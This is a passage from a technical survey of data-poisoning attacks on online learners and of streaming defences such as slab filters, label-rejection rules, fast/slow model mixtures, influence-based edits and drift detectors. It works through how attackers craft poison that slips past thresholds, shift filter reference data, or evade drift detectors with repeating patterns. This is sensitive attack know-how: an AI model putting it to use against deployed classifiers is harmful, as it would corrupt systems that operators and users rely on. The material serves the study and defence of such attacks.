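On live data, the attacker can't know later honest examples in advance, so the task is harder than in Koh and colleagues' experiments. But the attacks do not depend on the victim training to completion. When Koh and colleagues tested a learner that made a single pass through the data by stochastic gradient descent, the attacks stayed effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage.

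Steinhardt and colleagues' bound covers one round of training. If the operator recalculates the filter's centres each week from the data that passed the previous filter, an attacker can move them a little further each time, as with the moving-centre detector. The finding that two data sets were safe with up to 5 per cent poison therefore does not extend to 5 per cent every week for a year. The bound also assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under concept drift.

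Drift also affects the filters. A filter that discards the most unusual 5 per cent of messages will tend to remove the first examples of a new kind of honest message. If the operator refilters the whole archive at every refit and permanently deletes what fails, about 40 per cent of the original data will be gone after ten rounds, even without an attack. A filter based on trusted examples need not discard a fixed share, but those examples, like RONI's pool, go out of date.

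There is little evidence on how well filters work when poisoning and drift occur together. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random to exclude drict, because otherwise they could not have told whether errors came from the attack or from a real change in the data. A learner that updates after every example also has no batch to rank, so it has to apply a limit, such as a sphere or slab, to each point as it arrives.

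## Filters on a data stream: when poisoning is fast, slow or impossible

Suppose a logistic regression model has a single weight θ and predicts a positive label when θx is above zero. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−yθx)), so online gradient descent changes the weight after each example to

θ + η·y·x / (1 + exp(yθx))

Let the learning rate η be 1 and let the weight θ start at 2. All honest examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and the model labels them correctly. An attacker sends three examples with x = 1 and the label −1. The weight falls to about 1.12, then 0.37, then −0.22, and the model gets every honest example wrong. A single honest example then brings the weight back to about 0.33, and the model works again. If that honest example had arrived before the poison, it would have raised the weight only from 2 to 2.12, and the three poison examples would have left it at −0.16, so whether the model works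 after these four examples depends on their order.

Order matters this much because logistic regression learns most from examples it gets wrong. When θ is 2, a poison example moves the weight by 0.88 and an honest one moves it by 0.12. Each additional honest example therefore protects the model less as its fit to the honest data improves.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attacker by the models they want to damage. Let f(θ) be the error of model θ, and let θₜ be the model at step t of a stream of T examples. If an operator trains in one pass over the stream and then deploys the result, a semi-online attacker maximises only the final model's error, f(θ_T). If the model makes predictions while it learns, a fully online attacker maximises the sum of f(θₜ) over all T steps.

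In the 2018 paper, both attackers know the whole stream in advance and may alter up to K examples. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri let the attackers insert examples instead. Their semi-online attacker still knows the whole stream and can insert up to K examples anywhere. Their fully online attacker knows only what has arrived so far and can insert examples only at set times. Both of these attackers know the learning algorithm and the filter.

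An attacker who sends all the poison at the end needs to know only the current model and that training is about to stop. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker knows the whole stream.

### Where in the stream poison does most damage

Wang and Chaudhuri traced each example's effect through all the later updates to find the best ones to alter. They tested their attacks on four tasks, using streams of only 400 examples and three learning-rate schedules: constant, shrinking as 1/√t, and shrinking as 1/t.

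The semi-online attacks altered examples near the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or followed the 1/√t schedule, and near the start when it followed the 1/t schedule. An early example loses some of its effect because later clean examples push the model back and regularisation shrinks the weights. But a falling learning rate makes early steps longer than later ones. Over 400 examples, the last step is 20 times shorter than the first with the 1/√t schedule and 400 times shorter with the 1/t schedule. Only with the 1/t schedule did the long early steps matter more than the later corrections.

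All the attacks did more damage under the 1/t schedule. A rapidly falling learning rate limits the effect of late poison, but it also makes the model depend more on the first few examples, which an attacker may have supplied.

In the fully online setting, the most effective attack usually altered some examples at the start and then others at regular intervals, so that the model could not recover. Wang and Chaudhuri still found this setting harder to attack. Attacks that took account of order did more damage than placing points crafted by the 2012 SVM method at random positions or flipping labels.

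As a defence, Wang and Chaudhuri suggested predicting with the average of all the models from the second half of the stream. If 100 poison examples arrive at the end of a stream of 10,000, they affect only the last 100 of the 5,000 averaged models, or 2 per cent. However, averaging delays the response to concept drift, and they left the study of its security for future work.

### Why a limit on length is not enough

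The 2019 paper studies what an attacker can do when a filter checks every example. The semi-online attacker wants the final model to lie within a distance ε of a target model θ*, such as the trained model with every weight reversed.

The simplest filter accepts any example whose feature vector has a length of at most R. Suppose the honest stream has left the model at θ. The attacker sends x = γ(θ* − θ) with a positive label, and the model moves to

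θ + [ηγ / (1 + exp(γ θ·(θ* − θ)))] (θ* − θ)

This point lies on the straight line from θ to θ*. The attacker only has to choose γ so that x passes the filter and the step does not overshoot. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that each such example removes at least some fixed fraction c of the remaining distance. If the starting distance is D, the number of examples needed is therefore at most about

K = ln(D/ε) / (−ln(1 − c))

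The number of examples the attack needs grows logarithmically with the desired precision. If c is 0.1, getting 100 times closer to the target takes 44 examples, and getting 10,000 times closer takes 88. No value of R above zero prevents the attack.

A small c can still make the attack slow in practice. When R is small, c is about ηR/(2D). Suppose an attacker wants to reverse a model of length 1 and sends the longest vector the filter accepts at every step but the last. With R = 1 and a learning rate of 1, this takes four examples. With a learning rate of 0.01 it takes about 435, and if R is also cut to 0.1 it takes about 4,000. An operator can gain time with a low learning rate or a tight limit, but the low rate also slows learning from honest data, and the tight limit discards long honest examples.

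The calculation depends on the number of poison examples, not their share of the stream. With a constant learning rate, 435 poison examples at the end of the stream reverse the model whether they follow a thousand honest examples or a million, if the honest examples leave the model in the same state.

### Which directions a filter leaves open

Sphere and slab filters restrict where an example may lie relative to the centre of its class. To see what this prevents, we can replace every negative example x with a positive example −x, which changes the model in exactly the same way. All examples are then positive, and each update adds a positive multiple of the example to θ, as long as the model has no offset or regularisation.

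Suppose the permitted examples, after this mirroring, all lie in a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Any sum of positive multiples of these examples is then a positive multiple of some point in the set. If no point in the set is a positive multiple of θ* − θ, no number of examples can produce the target. But if the filter permits a short line segment from the origin in the direction of θ* − θ, the attacker can use the same attack as before with shorter vectors.

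In the earlier example of sphere and slab filters, the class centres were at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). After mirroring, both spheres are centred at (2, 0). With a radius of 1, the sphere covers only directions within 30 degrees of the horizontal axis. If the model starts at (1, 0), the attacker can tilt it by at most 30 degrees, so cannot reverse it. The permitted positive examples also lie within 30 degrees of the axis, so the model would still classify all of them correctly. A radius of 1.9 allows directions up to about 72 degrees from the axis. Once the radius exceeds 2, the sphere contains the origin, and the attacker can move the model in any direction.

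A slab filter with a threshold of 4 requires the mirrored examples to have a first coordinate between 1 and 3, but does not restrict the second. The attacker can't lower the model's first weight and so can't reverse the model, but with enough examples can tilt it by almost 90 degrees. More generally, if neither slab contains the origin and each class centre lies on its expected side, permitted examples can only increase θ·(μ₊ − μ₋), the gap between the model's scores for the two centres. The model will still separate the two centres but may misclassify many points around them.

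The fourth defence is a labelling oracle, a trusted source that gives every example its correct label. Suppose the correct label is the sign of v·x for some fixed v. Every mirrored example then has v·x > 0, so the attacker can move the model only in directions d with v·d > 0. If v and the current model are both (1, 0), the attacker can easily move the model to (1.1, 5), which misclassifies the positive point (2, −2). The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also showed that correct labels don't prevent poisoning when the attacker chooses the features.

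These are the conditions in symbols, with u = θ* − θ for the required movement and β = μ₊ − μ₋ for the line between the centres:

| Filter | Attack is fast if | Target is out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most R | always | never |
| Sphere of radius r | r > ‖μ₊‖ or r > ‖μ₋‖ | u·μ₊ < 0 < u·μ₋, and r is less than the distance from each centre to the plane u·x = 0 |
| Slab with threshold s | −s < β·μ₊ < s or −s < β·μ₋ < s | β·u < 0, β·μ₊ > s and −β·μ₋ > s |
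| Labelling oracle with a straight boundary v | v·u > 0 | v·u ≤ 0 |

The impossibility results also apply to poison inserted earlier in the stream, if u is measured from the starting model. The sum then includes the honest examples that pass the filter.

When neither condition in a row holds, the attack may be fast, slow or impossible. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a single weight of 0.5, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1. An attacker who can choose any feature value up to 10 needs one example, with x ≈ 1.63. If the filter accepts only x = 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it accepts only x = 20, at least 551. The model already classifies these extreme points very confidently, so each one barely changes the weight. If the filter accepts only x = 2.5, the first example raises the weight to about 1.06 and further examples can only raise it more, so the attacker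 can never reach exactly 1.

That last case also shows a weakness of the impossibility results, which is that they concern one exact target model. An attacker who wants to cause errors may do just as well with a nearby model or a different harmful one.

### One feature or ten thousand

A fully online attacker can't send a long run of poison, because honest examples keep arriving in between. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the damage then depends heavily on the learning task, even when the poison fraction and the limit on length stay the same. The two cases they give both use a learning rate of 1 and insert one poison example after every ten honest ones.

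The easier task has one feature, and its honest examples are like those at the start of this section. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of them. Once the weight is negative, a poison example lowers it by at most ½, while an honest example raises it by at least ½. A poison example that pushes the weight below zero leaves it no lower than −½, and one honest example then brings it back to at least zero. Each poison example can therefore cause at most one error.

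The harder task has 10,000 features, but each honest example uses only one, chosen at random. The model learns the correct sign of that feature's weight from the example, which raises the weight by about ½. The attacker picks 1,000 weights that are not yet negative and sends one example that lowers each by at least 0.016. This example has length 1, like an honest one, so a filter on length can't distinguish them. It lowers the weights by at least 15.8 in total, while ten honest examples raise them by at most 5.2.

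On average, a given feature occurs in one of every 10,000 honest examples. Between one occurrence and the next, the attacker sends 1,000 poison examples. These are enough to lower every weight 100 times, when about 32 times would cancel what the model learned from the honest example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that, with a probability above 99 per cent, the model misclassifies at least half of the first million honest examples. Without poison, it would classify each feature correctly after seeing it once. Spam filters are similarly vulnerable on rare words, as in the dictionary attack.

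van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, studied a more general version of this setting. They measured the learner's regret but counted only the rounds with clean data. They proved that a simple filter on extreme gradients limits the added cost of k corrupted examples to O(k), meaning a constant multiple of k, and that no method can improve on this in general. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the stream, k grows in proportion to its length, so the guarantee on the average loss stops improving however long the learner trains. Assuming that the data are independent draws from one distribution does not remove the problem.

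The constant can be large. In the task with 10,000 features, each poison example caused at least five errors on average.

### Tests on four data sets

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the length, sphere and slab filters on breast cancer records, film reviews, images of the digits 1 and 7, and images of bags and sandals. They left out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling function for real data. They trained a linear classifier by online logistic regression and used separate clean data to set the class centres and the filter's threshold.

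In the semi-online tests, the attacker appended 80 examples to the cancer stream, 100 to each image stream (1.25 per cent of the clean stream) and 200 to the film reviews (2 per cent). The length filter was weak. The sphere filter behaved as the theory predicts, blocking the attack at tight thresholds and failing at loose ones. The slab filter showed the same pattern on the film reviews but was strong on the other three data sets.

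The data sets differ because of their geometry. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri centred the features, so the origin was the average of all the data. A sphere or slab contains the origin if the filter would accept that average point as a member of the class. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the class centres for the digits were well separated, so a point halfway between them looks unusual for either class. The centres of positive and negative film reviews are much closer together relative to the spread of the data, so a filter must discard many clean reviews before it excludes the average point.

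At tight thresholds, the attacker often failed to reach the target even where the theory predicted a fast attack. The learning rates, 0.05 for the cancer data and 0.01 for the other datasets, were too low for 80 to 200 examples to be enough. When Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri raised the rate to 1, the attacker came close to the target in these cases. Where the theory predicted that the attacker could not reach the target, the higher rate did not help, and the error on clean test data stayed low.

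An earlier version of the paper also tested an attack that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had designed to get past filters on batch data. It was mostly ineffective on a stream, even though the attacker could choose the best of about a hundred orderings. The attack assumes that the learner fits all the poisoned and honest data at once. It does not account for a stream learner updating after each example, which makes the effect of each poisoned example depend on the ones before it.

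In the fully online tests, the attacker supplied 10 per cent of the stream. The slab filter was again the strongest. When the attacker's share rose to 20 per cent, the error rate stayed low with the slab filter but climbed with the length filter. The sphere filter performed between the two and typically kept the error rate below the share of poison. The film reviews were the easiest data to attack and the cancer data the hardest.

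The best thresholds usually kept 70 or 90 per cent of the data. A tighter filter left the learner too few honest examples to learn well, and a looser one let in more harmful poison. The operator must choose a threshold without knowing what attack to expect, and the 70 per cent setting discards 30 per cent of the data even if no attack comes.

The tests may also overstate how well the slab filter works. Three of the four main attacks in the earlier version tried to reverse the model, which a slab prevents. The fourth searched directly for examples that would increase the error, but its search could get stuck on a poor solution. An attacker who tilted the model in directions that the slab does not restrict might do better.

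### How the learning rate changes the result

Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, tested the slab filter at several learning rates as a baseline for their own method. One of their attacks placed poison at the end of the stream and kept it within the permitted range of each feature. Nearly all of that poison passed the filter. The table gives the filtered learner's test accuracy when the attacker's budget was 10 per cent of the training data. The last column uses the decreasing learning-rate schedule that scikit-learn calls "optimal".

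| Data | Honest data kept | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.09 | "Optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 43.3% | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 85.8 |
| Banknotes | 76.5% | 83.9 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 44.2 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 60.8% | 97.7 | 92.4 | 83.4 | 66.4 |
| Spam | 69.8% | 89.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Breast cancer | 97.8% | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Bags and sandals | 90.9% | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

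At a learning rate of 0.01, the result for the digits agrees with Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's favourable view of the slab. At 0.09, with the same filter and poison budget, accuracy was only 83.4 per cent. On the spam data, accuracy had already fallen by about 20 percentage points at 0.05. The slab therefore seemed strong in the earlier tests partly because the learning rate was too low for 100 poison examples to do much.

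Some of the low figures in the table are not due to poisoning. The banknote classifier scored 44.2 per cent under the "optimal" schedule at budgets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, so the schedule or the filter may have been the cause. By contrast, accuracy on the digits at a rate of 0.05 fell from 97.2 to 92.4 to 87.1 per cent as the attacker's budget grew.

An operator who expects concept drift will want a learning rate high enough to follow it, but a high rate leaves a filter the least time to help. The filter can also interfere with learning. On the Australian credit data, it discarded more than half of the honest examples, even though the experiment had no drift.

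### Poisoning the reference data

The theorems and most of the experiments assume that the defender sets the filter using clean reference data that the attacker can't touch. The earlier version of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's paper dropped this assumption. The attacker first added 5, 10 or 20 poison examples to the reference data for every 100 clean ones, and then attacked the stream.

In the two-dimensional example, a sphere of radius 1.5 around (2, 0) excludes the origin. If the attacker adds 20 positive examples at (−2, 0) to the 100 clean ones in the reference data, which are centred at (2, 0), the centre moves to about (1.33, 0). A sphere of the same radius around the new centre contains the origin, so the attacker can move the model in any direction, and a previously impossible attack becomes fast.

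The sphere filter got worse as contamination increased, and at 20 per cent it failed completely on both image tasks and on the film reviews. The slab filter did better, and on each data set at least one threshold still gave high accuracy. But Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found those thresholds by measuring accuracy on clean test data, and a defender whose reference data may be poisoned has no such test to rely on.

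Defences for neural networks can be far more sensitive to contamination. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) examined batch methods that rely on a trusted set. When 1 per cent of that set was poisoned, the AUC of one method for detecting networks with hidden backdoors fell by almost 40 per cent. AUC measures how well the method separates these networks from clean ones. According to *SAGE*, the same study found that five representative defences collapsed with less than 1 per cent contamination, and that a single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than guessing.

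Checking the reference data by hand may not prevent this. In that study, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels.

The 2019 theorems also describe a fixed filter. They do not bound how far an attacker could move the filter if the operator keeps refreshing the reference data with examples that passed it.

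## Streaming defences that watch what new data do to the model

Sphere and slab filters test a new example's position relative to the class centres without using the model's current state, although the harm an example does depends heavily on that state. RONI measured each message's effect by training small spam filters with and without it, but that is too slow for a learner that updates continuously. Since 2019, several groups have proposed faster tests based on the learner's behaviour.

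Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) described two streaming defences in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*. One rejects examples that disagree strongly with the current model, and the other combines two models that learn at different speeds.

### Rejecting improbable labels

Many classifiers give each possible label a probability. Write f(y | x; θ) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives label y for features x. The first defence rejects a new example (xₜ, yₜ) if

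f(yₜ | xₜ; θₜ) < β

where β is a threshold below 1. After a rejection the model stays as it was, so θₜ₊₁ = θₜ. The test takes a single prediction and needs no clean reference data, but it assumes that the model is already fairly accurate and stable. Each class needs its own rejection test, because an attack on one class may hardly change the overall error.

To test the rule, Collinge and colleagues designed an attack for online learners. The attacker looks for the features that will cause the most errors after the victim's next gradient step. This is easier than the 2012 attack on SVMs, because the attacker has to predict only one update, rather than a whole training run. But honest examples keep arriving between poisoned ones, and a point that is ideal for one state of the model may be poor for the next. Before crafting each point, the attacker therefore trains a copy of the model on a random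 sample of honest data mixed with the poison crafted so far.

The victim was a logistic regression classifier for handwritten digits that updated after every 32 images. The attacker tried to make it confuse 6s with 9s, and poison made up 10 per cent of the data during the attack. Without a defence, the error between those two digits rose from 12 to 25 per cent. With β = 0.1, the error did not rise, and the rule did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

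However, the attacker prepared the poison for an undefended model. Collinge and colleagues expected the rule to force attackers into subtler and more persistent methods, but did not test any. In logistic regression, the size of an update is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the point's label. A point that barely passes a threshold of 0.1 therefore still produces an update 90 per cent as large as the maximum for a point of its length.

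Suppose the earlier model, with a single weight and a learning rate of 1, starts with a weight of 3, and all honest examples have x = 1 and a positive label. Without a defence, four examples with x = 1 and a negative label reverse the model by making its weight negative. The first of these fails the rule, because the model gives its label a probability of only 0.047. The attacker can instead start with a negative label at x = 0.7, which the model gives a probability of 0.109. This lowers the weight to 2.38. One more negative example with x = 0.9 and three with x = 1 then bring the weight to −0.45, so the attack takes five examples instead of four.

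The rule can also prevent recovery. If the attacker sends nine more examples with x = 1 before any honest ones arrive, the weight falls to −2.25. The model then gives honest examples a probability below 0.1, so the defence rejects all of them and the model stays reversed.

### Mixing a fast learner with a slow one

The second defence trains two classifiers on the same stream, one with a high learning rate and one with a low rate. It combines their predicted probabilities:

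f = λₜ f_fast + (1 − λₜ) f_slow

The fast learner follows genuine changes quickly, while the slow one barely reacts to a short attack. To set the balance, the defence adjusts the weight λ by gradient descent on validation data:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − α ∂L/∂λ

Here L is the mixture's loss on the validation data, and α sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises if giving more weight to the fast learner would reduce the loss. Engineers had already used this scheme to combine signal filters in changing conditions.

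Collinge and colleagues again used handwritten digits. The two learners had learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and both first trained on 10,000 images. This time the attacker wanted to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind, and supplied 17 per cent of the data during the attack. To keep λ responsive, Collinge and colleagues had limited it to between 0.08 and 0.92. It started at the upper limit, fell gradually to the lower limit as the attack continued, and returned to the upper limit once the fast learner had recovered.

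If the fast learner gives the correct digit a probability of 0.2 during an attack and the slow learner gives it 0.9, lowering λ from 0.92 to 0.08 raises the mixture's probability for that digit from 0.26 to 0.84.

The attacker did not adapt to this defence either. Because λ moves gradually, the fast learner still dominates at the start of each attack. An attacker could stop when the slow learner takes over, wait for λ to rise, and attack again. A long attack is also a problem because the slow learner trains on the same poisoned data, and once both models are bad, no value of λ gives good predictions.

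The defence also depended on 200 clean validation images, about 20 for each digit. Collinge and colleagues mention using recent training data instead, but during an attack this would include poison, which the fast learner may fit better than the slow one. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that learn a series of tasks. Accuracy on validation data from the poisoned task looked reasonable, although accuracy on clean test data had dropped sharply.

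### Changing a point to reduce its influence

Seetharaman and colleagues add a second step to the slab filter. It estimates how far each accepted example would move the model, and changes the example's features if the answer is too far. The estimate uses the influence formula from the attacks on SVMs and image classifiers. For a new example z,

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z)

This is a list of estimated changes, one for each parameter. The defence uses its length, ‖I(z)‖, as the example's influence score. For each new example, it follows these steps:

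1. Discard the example if it falls outside the slab, which the defender calculates from clean data before the stream begins.
2. Compute the influence score and compare it with the average score of recent examples.
3. If the score is at or above that average, change the features step by step in the direction that lowers the score. Leave the label alone.
4. Update the model on the changed example, or on the original if the score did not need lowering or the change failed to lower it.

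For logistic regression, the score is

‖I(z)‖ = |p − y| · ‖H⁻¹x‖

where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and p is the model's predicted probability of a positive label. The defence can lower the score by shrinking the features or by moving them to where the model already predicts the given label. In the one-weight model, suppose the weight is 2 and a poison example has x = 1 and a negative label. Training on it would lower the weight by 0.88. If the defence first moves x to 0.5, the weight falls by only 0.37.

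The score measures the size of the change, not whether it is harmful. A clean example that corrects a serious error can score as highly as poison, whereas RONI would at least check its effect on validation messages. Unless all the scores are equal, some examples will be above average, so the defence alters clean data even when nobody is attacking. On a small artificial data set without poison, the classifier's accuracy on the training data fell from 76 per cent with no defence to 68 per cent with the slab filter and 66 per cent with both steps.

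### Where the influence step helped

Seetharaman and colleagues tested the defence on the six data sets from the earlier table of slab results. The streams had 300 to 1,000 examples. For the two image tasks, the defender also had 8,000 clean examples, eight times as many as the stream contained.

One attack was the end-of-stream attack used for that table, and the other was by Collinge and colleagues. The table below gives test accuracy in per cent, first with the slab filter alone and then with both steps. The poison budget of 10 per cent and the "optimal" learning-rate schedule are the same as before.

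| Data | End of stream, rate 0.09 | End of stream, "optimal" | Collinge attack, rate 0.09 | Collinge attack, "optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 87.9 → 87.9 | 85.8 → 85.8 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 57.4 → 62.1 |
| Banknotes | 76.4 → 58.0 | 44.2 → 44.2 | 91.6 → 89.5 | 94.9 → 97.6 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 83.4 → 82.2 | 66.4 → 77.5 | 98.0 → 98.1 | 58.4 → 92.2 |
| Spam | 63.7 → 64.6 | 62.5 → 64.5 | 72.8 → 72.3 | 71.8 → 68.9 |
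| Breast cancer | 94.0 → 94.0 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 52.0 → 68.0 | 49.0 → 71.0 |
| Bags and sandals | 98.8 → 98.8 | 98.8 → 98.8 | 69.7 → 73.7 | 98.1 → 98.1 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the influence step made almost no difference. Its largest gain, from 58.4 to 92.2 per cent on the digits, probably had little to do with poison. Both figures were the same whether the attacker's budget was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, and Seetharaman and colleagues report that the slab filter had already removed most or all of this attack's points. The learning-rate schedule may have been a poor fit for the data, and the influence step would then have helped by making the updates smaller.

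The end-of-stream attack on the digits gives better evidence, because nearly all of its poison passed the slab. Under the "optimal" schedule, the influence step raised accuracy by about 5, 11 and 14 percentage points as the budget rose from 5 to 10 to 15 per cent. But on the banknotes at a rate of 0.09, the influence step reduced accuracy by 24, 18 and 14 points at the same three budgets.

Neither attack was designed to keep the influence score low. An attacker could do this by sending many points that each scored slightly below the recent average, and the defence would pass them on unchanged.

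### When honest mail looks like poison

Suppose a clinic's spam filter has learned that messages about a certain slimming drug are spam. The clinic then starts to prescribe the drug, and its staff receive legitimate mail from the manufacturer. The filter gives the first of these messages a 4 per cent chance of being legitimate and blocks it. A member of staff corrects the label, but the rejection rule discards the correction because 4 per cent is below its threshold of 10 per cent. The model doesn't change, so the next such message also scores 4 per cent, and the rule discards that correction too. The filter could go on blocking the manufacturer's mail indefinitely.

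A spammer who sells the same drug could use compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on similar messages, giving the learner the same features with the same label. A rule that sees only the examples and the model cannot accept one and reject the other, so the defender needs more information, such as who supplied the label or whether a trusted person agrees with it.

If the clinic's correction passed the slab filter, the influence step would treat it less harshly. But the step could weaken the features that made the message unusual, so the model would learn little about the drug. In the mixture, both learners would train on the original message. However, a validation set containing only old mail would favour the slow learner just when the fast one had become more accurate.

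Slower learning does not solve the problem, as Hu and Duan (2026) show in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They study models that learn from a series of batches and prove that some attacks rule out any guarantee of convergence to the correct answer. Their proof uses a model with one parameter, w, that averages its old value with each new batch:

wₜ = c·wₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)·(value estimated from the new batch)

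A larger c makes the model slower to change. If an attacker shifts every batch by the same amount Δ, the average error of w approaches Δ for any fixed c below 1. Starting from the correct value, the model moves halfway to the shifted value in about 7 batches if c is 0.9 and in about 69 if c is 0.99. A model that stops learning avoids this, but it can't correct errors it already has. Hu and Duan note that frequent attacks that shift the data can be statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change.

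### A drift detector for poisoned streams

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector for streams that may contain both poison and genuine change. It determines when a separate classifier needs to adapt.

They distinguish two kinds of attack. The first corrupts individual examples, which slows or distorts the classifier's response to a real change. The second sends a group of examples that form a consistent false pattern, which is harder to dismiss as noise. The group may imitate a new pattern, so the system adapts when it shouldn't, or repeat an old one, so the system misses a real change.

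The detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns the patterns in recent data, so data with different patterns produce larger errors. The reconstruction error for one example is

R = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)² )

where x̃ᵢ and ỹₖ are the reconstructed features and labels, and yₖ is 1 for the example's class and 0 for the others. The detector then works as follows:

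1. Average the reconstruction error over a small batch of 25 to 100 examples.
2. Fit a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
3. Use a statistical test to see whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one. If it doesn't, signal a drift.
4. Train the network on the batch, so that it keeps up with the stream.

Poison could corrupt the network during the last step, so the detector limits how much extreme examples can change the network's weights. It also has a noise model that can switch off inputs that appear corrupted.

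The design assumes that a genuine change becomes steadily more common as the stream continues, while attacks are intermittent and usually make up a small share of the data. This describes many attacks reasonably well, but a patient attacker can imitate a genuine change by making poisoned data steadily more common.

### Random flips and false patterns

Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 streams, six of them artificial, with between 1 million and 9.6 million examples each. In one test they flipped the labels of 5 to 25 per cent of the examples at random. In the other they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. A hundred patterns add 25,000 examples, at most 2.5 per cent of the original stream. They paired the same kind of decision tree with their detector and with five standard detectors.

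Their score compares the classifier's accuracy with and without poison. The published formula measures the share of accuracy lost, so lower scores should be better. But the new detector has the highest scores on all 12 streams, and Korycki and Krawczyk treat these as the best, so the figures probably show the share of accuracy kept. If so, these are the averages over the 12 streams:

| Attack | New detector | Best standard detector |
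|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| False patterns | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| False patterns, with only 5 to 30% of examples labelled | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Without its two protections, the network did only slightly better than the standard detectors. The limit on extreme examples helped more against flipped labels, and the noise model helped more against false patterns.

The simulated attackers did not know how the detector worked. The scores also don't show whether accuracy fell because the detector raised a false alarm, because it missed a real change, or because the tree trained on bad data. An operator choosing a detector would want to know how often each happened.

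Other studies have found ways to evade or mislead drift detectors. Many detectors compare the data in two periods. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some changes are undetectable by such a detector, however well it compares the periods. If it always compares the past week with the week before, a pattern that repeats every week looks the same in both. An attacker who sent identical poison every Monday could therefore escape notice once the pattern was established, although the first Monday might raise an alarm.

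In Hinder and colleagues' tests, a detector that compared two successive windows of 100 examples missed a repeating pattern, but one that compared recent data with all earlier data found it. Combining detectors can therefore catch some patterns that a single detector would miss.

Attackers can also target a detector that keeps learning. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attackers could poison a detector that retrains on the examples it rates as most unusual, although adding more poisoned data sometimes made the attack less successful.

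### Bursts, slow attacks and real drift

The three groups used different data, attacks and measures, so the defences can't be ranked from their results. Some entries below are test results, and the rest follow from how the defences work.

| Defence | Short burst | Slow attack | Real drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting improbable labels | Stopped an attack that ignored the rule | Accepts points just above the threshold | Rejects the examples that would correct the largest errors |
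| Fast and slow learners | The slow learner took over during the attack | Both learners eventually follow the poison | Adapts well if the validation data are current |
| Slab filter and influence step | Large gains in some tests, large losses in others | Leaves points with below-average influence unchanged | Weakens unusual examples that pass the slab |
| Korycki and Krawczyk's detector | Kept more accuracy than standard detectors against brief false patterns | May treat persistent poison as a genuine change | Detects drift, and the tests included both drift and poison |

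Slow attacks are the hardest case for all of these defences. The rejection rule and the influence step both evaluate new data using a model or an average that earlier poison may have shifted, which is the weakness the Boiling Frog attack exploited in network traffic detectors.

### Undoing suspicious updates

Hu and Duan's own defence is meant for attacks that poison only a few batches. It trains on each new batch, examines how the model changed, and undoes the change if it looks suspicious. The size of a change isn't enough to show whether it is harmful. Suppose a model starts at 0 and moves halfway to the value of each new batch, and honest batches have a value of 0. A poisoned batch with a value of 8 moves the model to 4, and the next honest batch moves it back to 2. Both changes are large, but the second reverses part of the damage done by the first.

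The defence therefore combines the two latest changes to cancel the effect of the model's earlier state. In this example, it doubles the latest change and subtracts the one before, which gives the difference between the values of the two latest batches. The size of this difference is the score. It is 8 when the poison arrives and 8 again when the first honest batch follows, but 0 after the second honest batch, even though the model is still moving back. If the score is far above its recent average, the defence undoes both of the latest updates, because either batch could be the poisoned one.

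In tests on two image collections, Hu and Duan divided the data into 100 batches and poisoned 10 of them. The defence detected every attack. For linear models, they prove that the expected squared error shrinks towards zero as the number of batches grows, if the number of poisoned batches stays fixed. They assume that the true relationship between features and labels never changes, so the proof doesn't cover concept drift.

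After undoing two updates, the defence no longer has the two earlier models it needs for a comparison, so it accepts the next batch without a check. This is useful if the data have changed permanently, because the defence loses two batches and then learns the new pattern. But an attack that lasts for several similar batches can get through the same way.

Checking updates may also miss poison whose effect looks ordinary. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) examines water plants that train a shared anomaly detector by exchanging model updates. A plant that trains correctly on false data produces an update with no obvious irregularity, and most standard screening rules missed such attacks. The paper proposes checking the data before training, using physical relationships that genuine sensor readings must satisfy. Unlike a model's own predictions, these relationships do not change when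 the model trains on poison.

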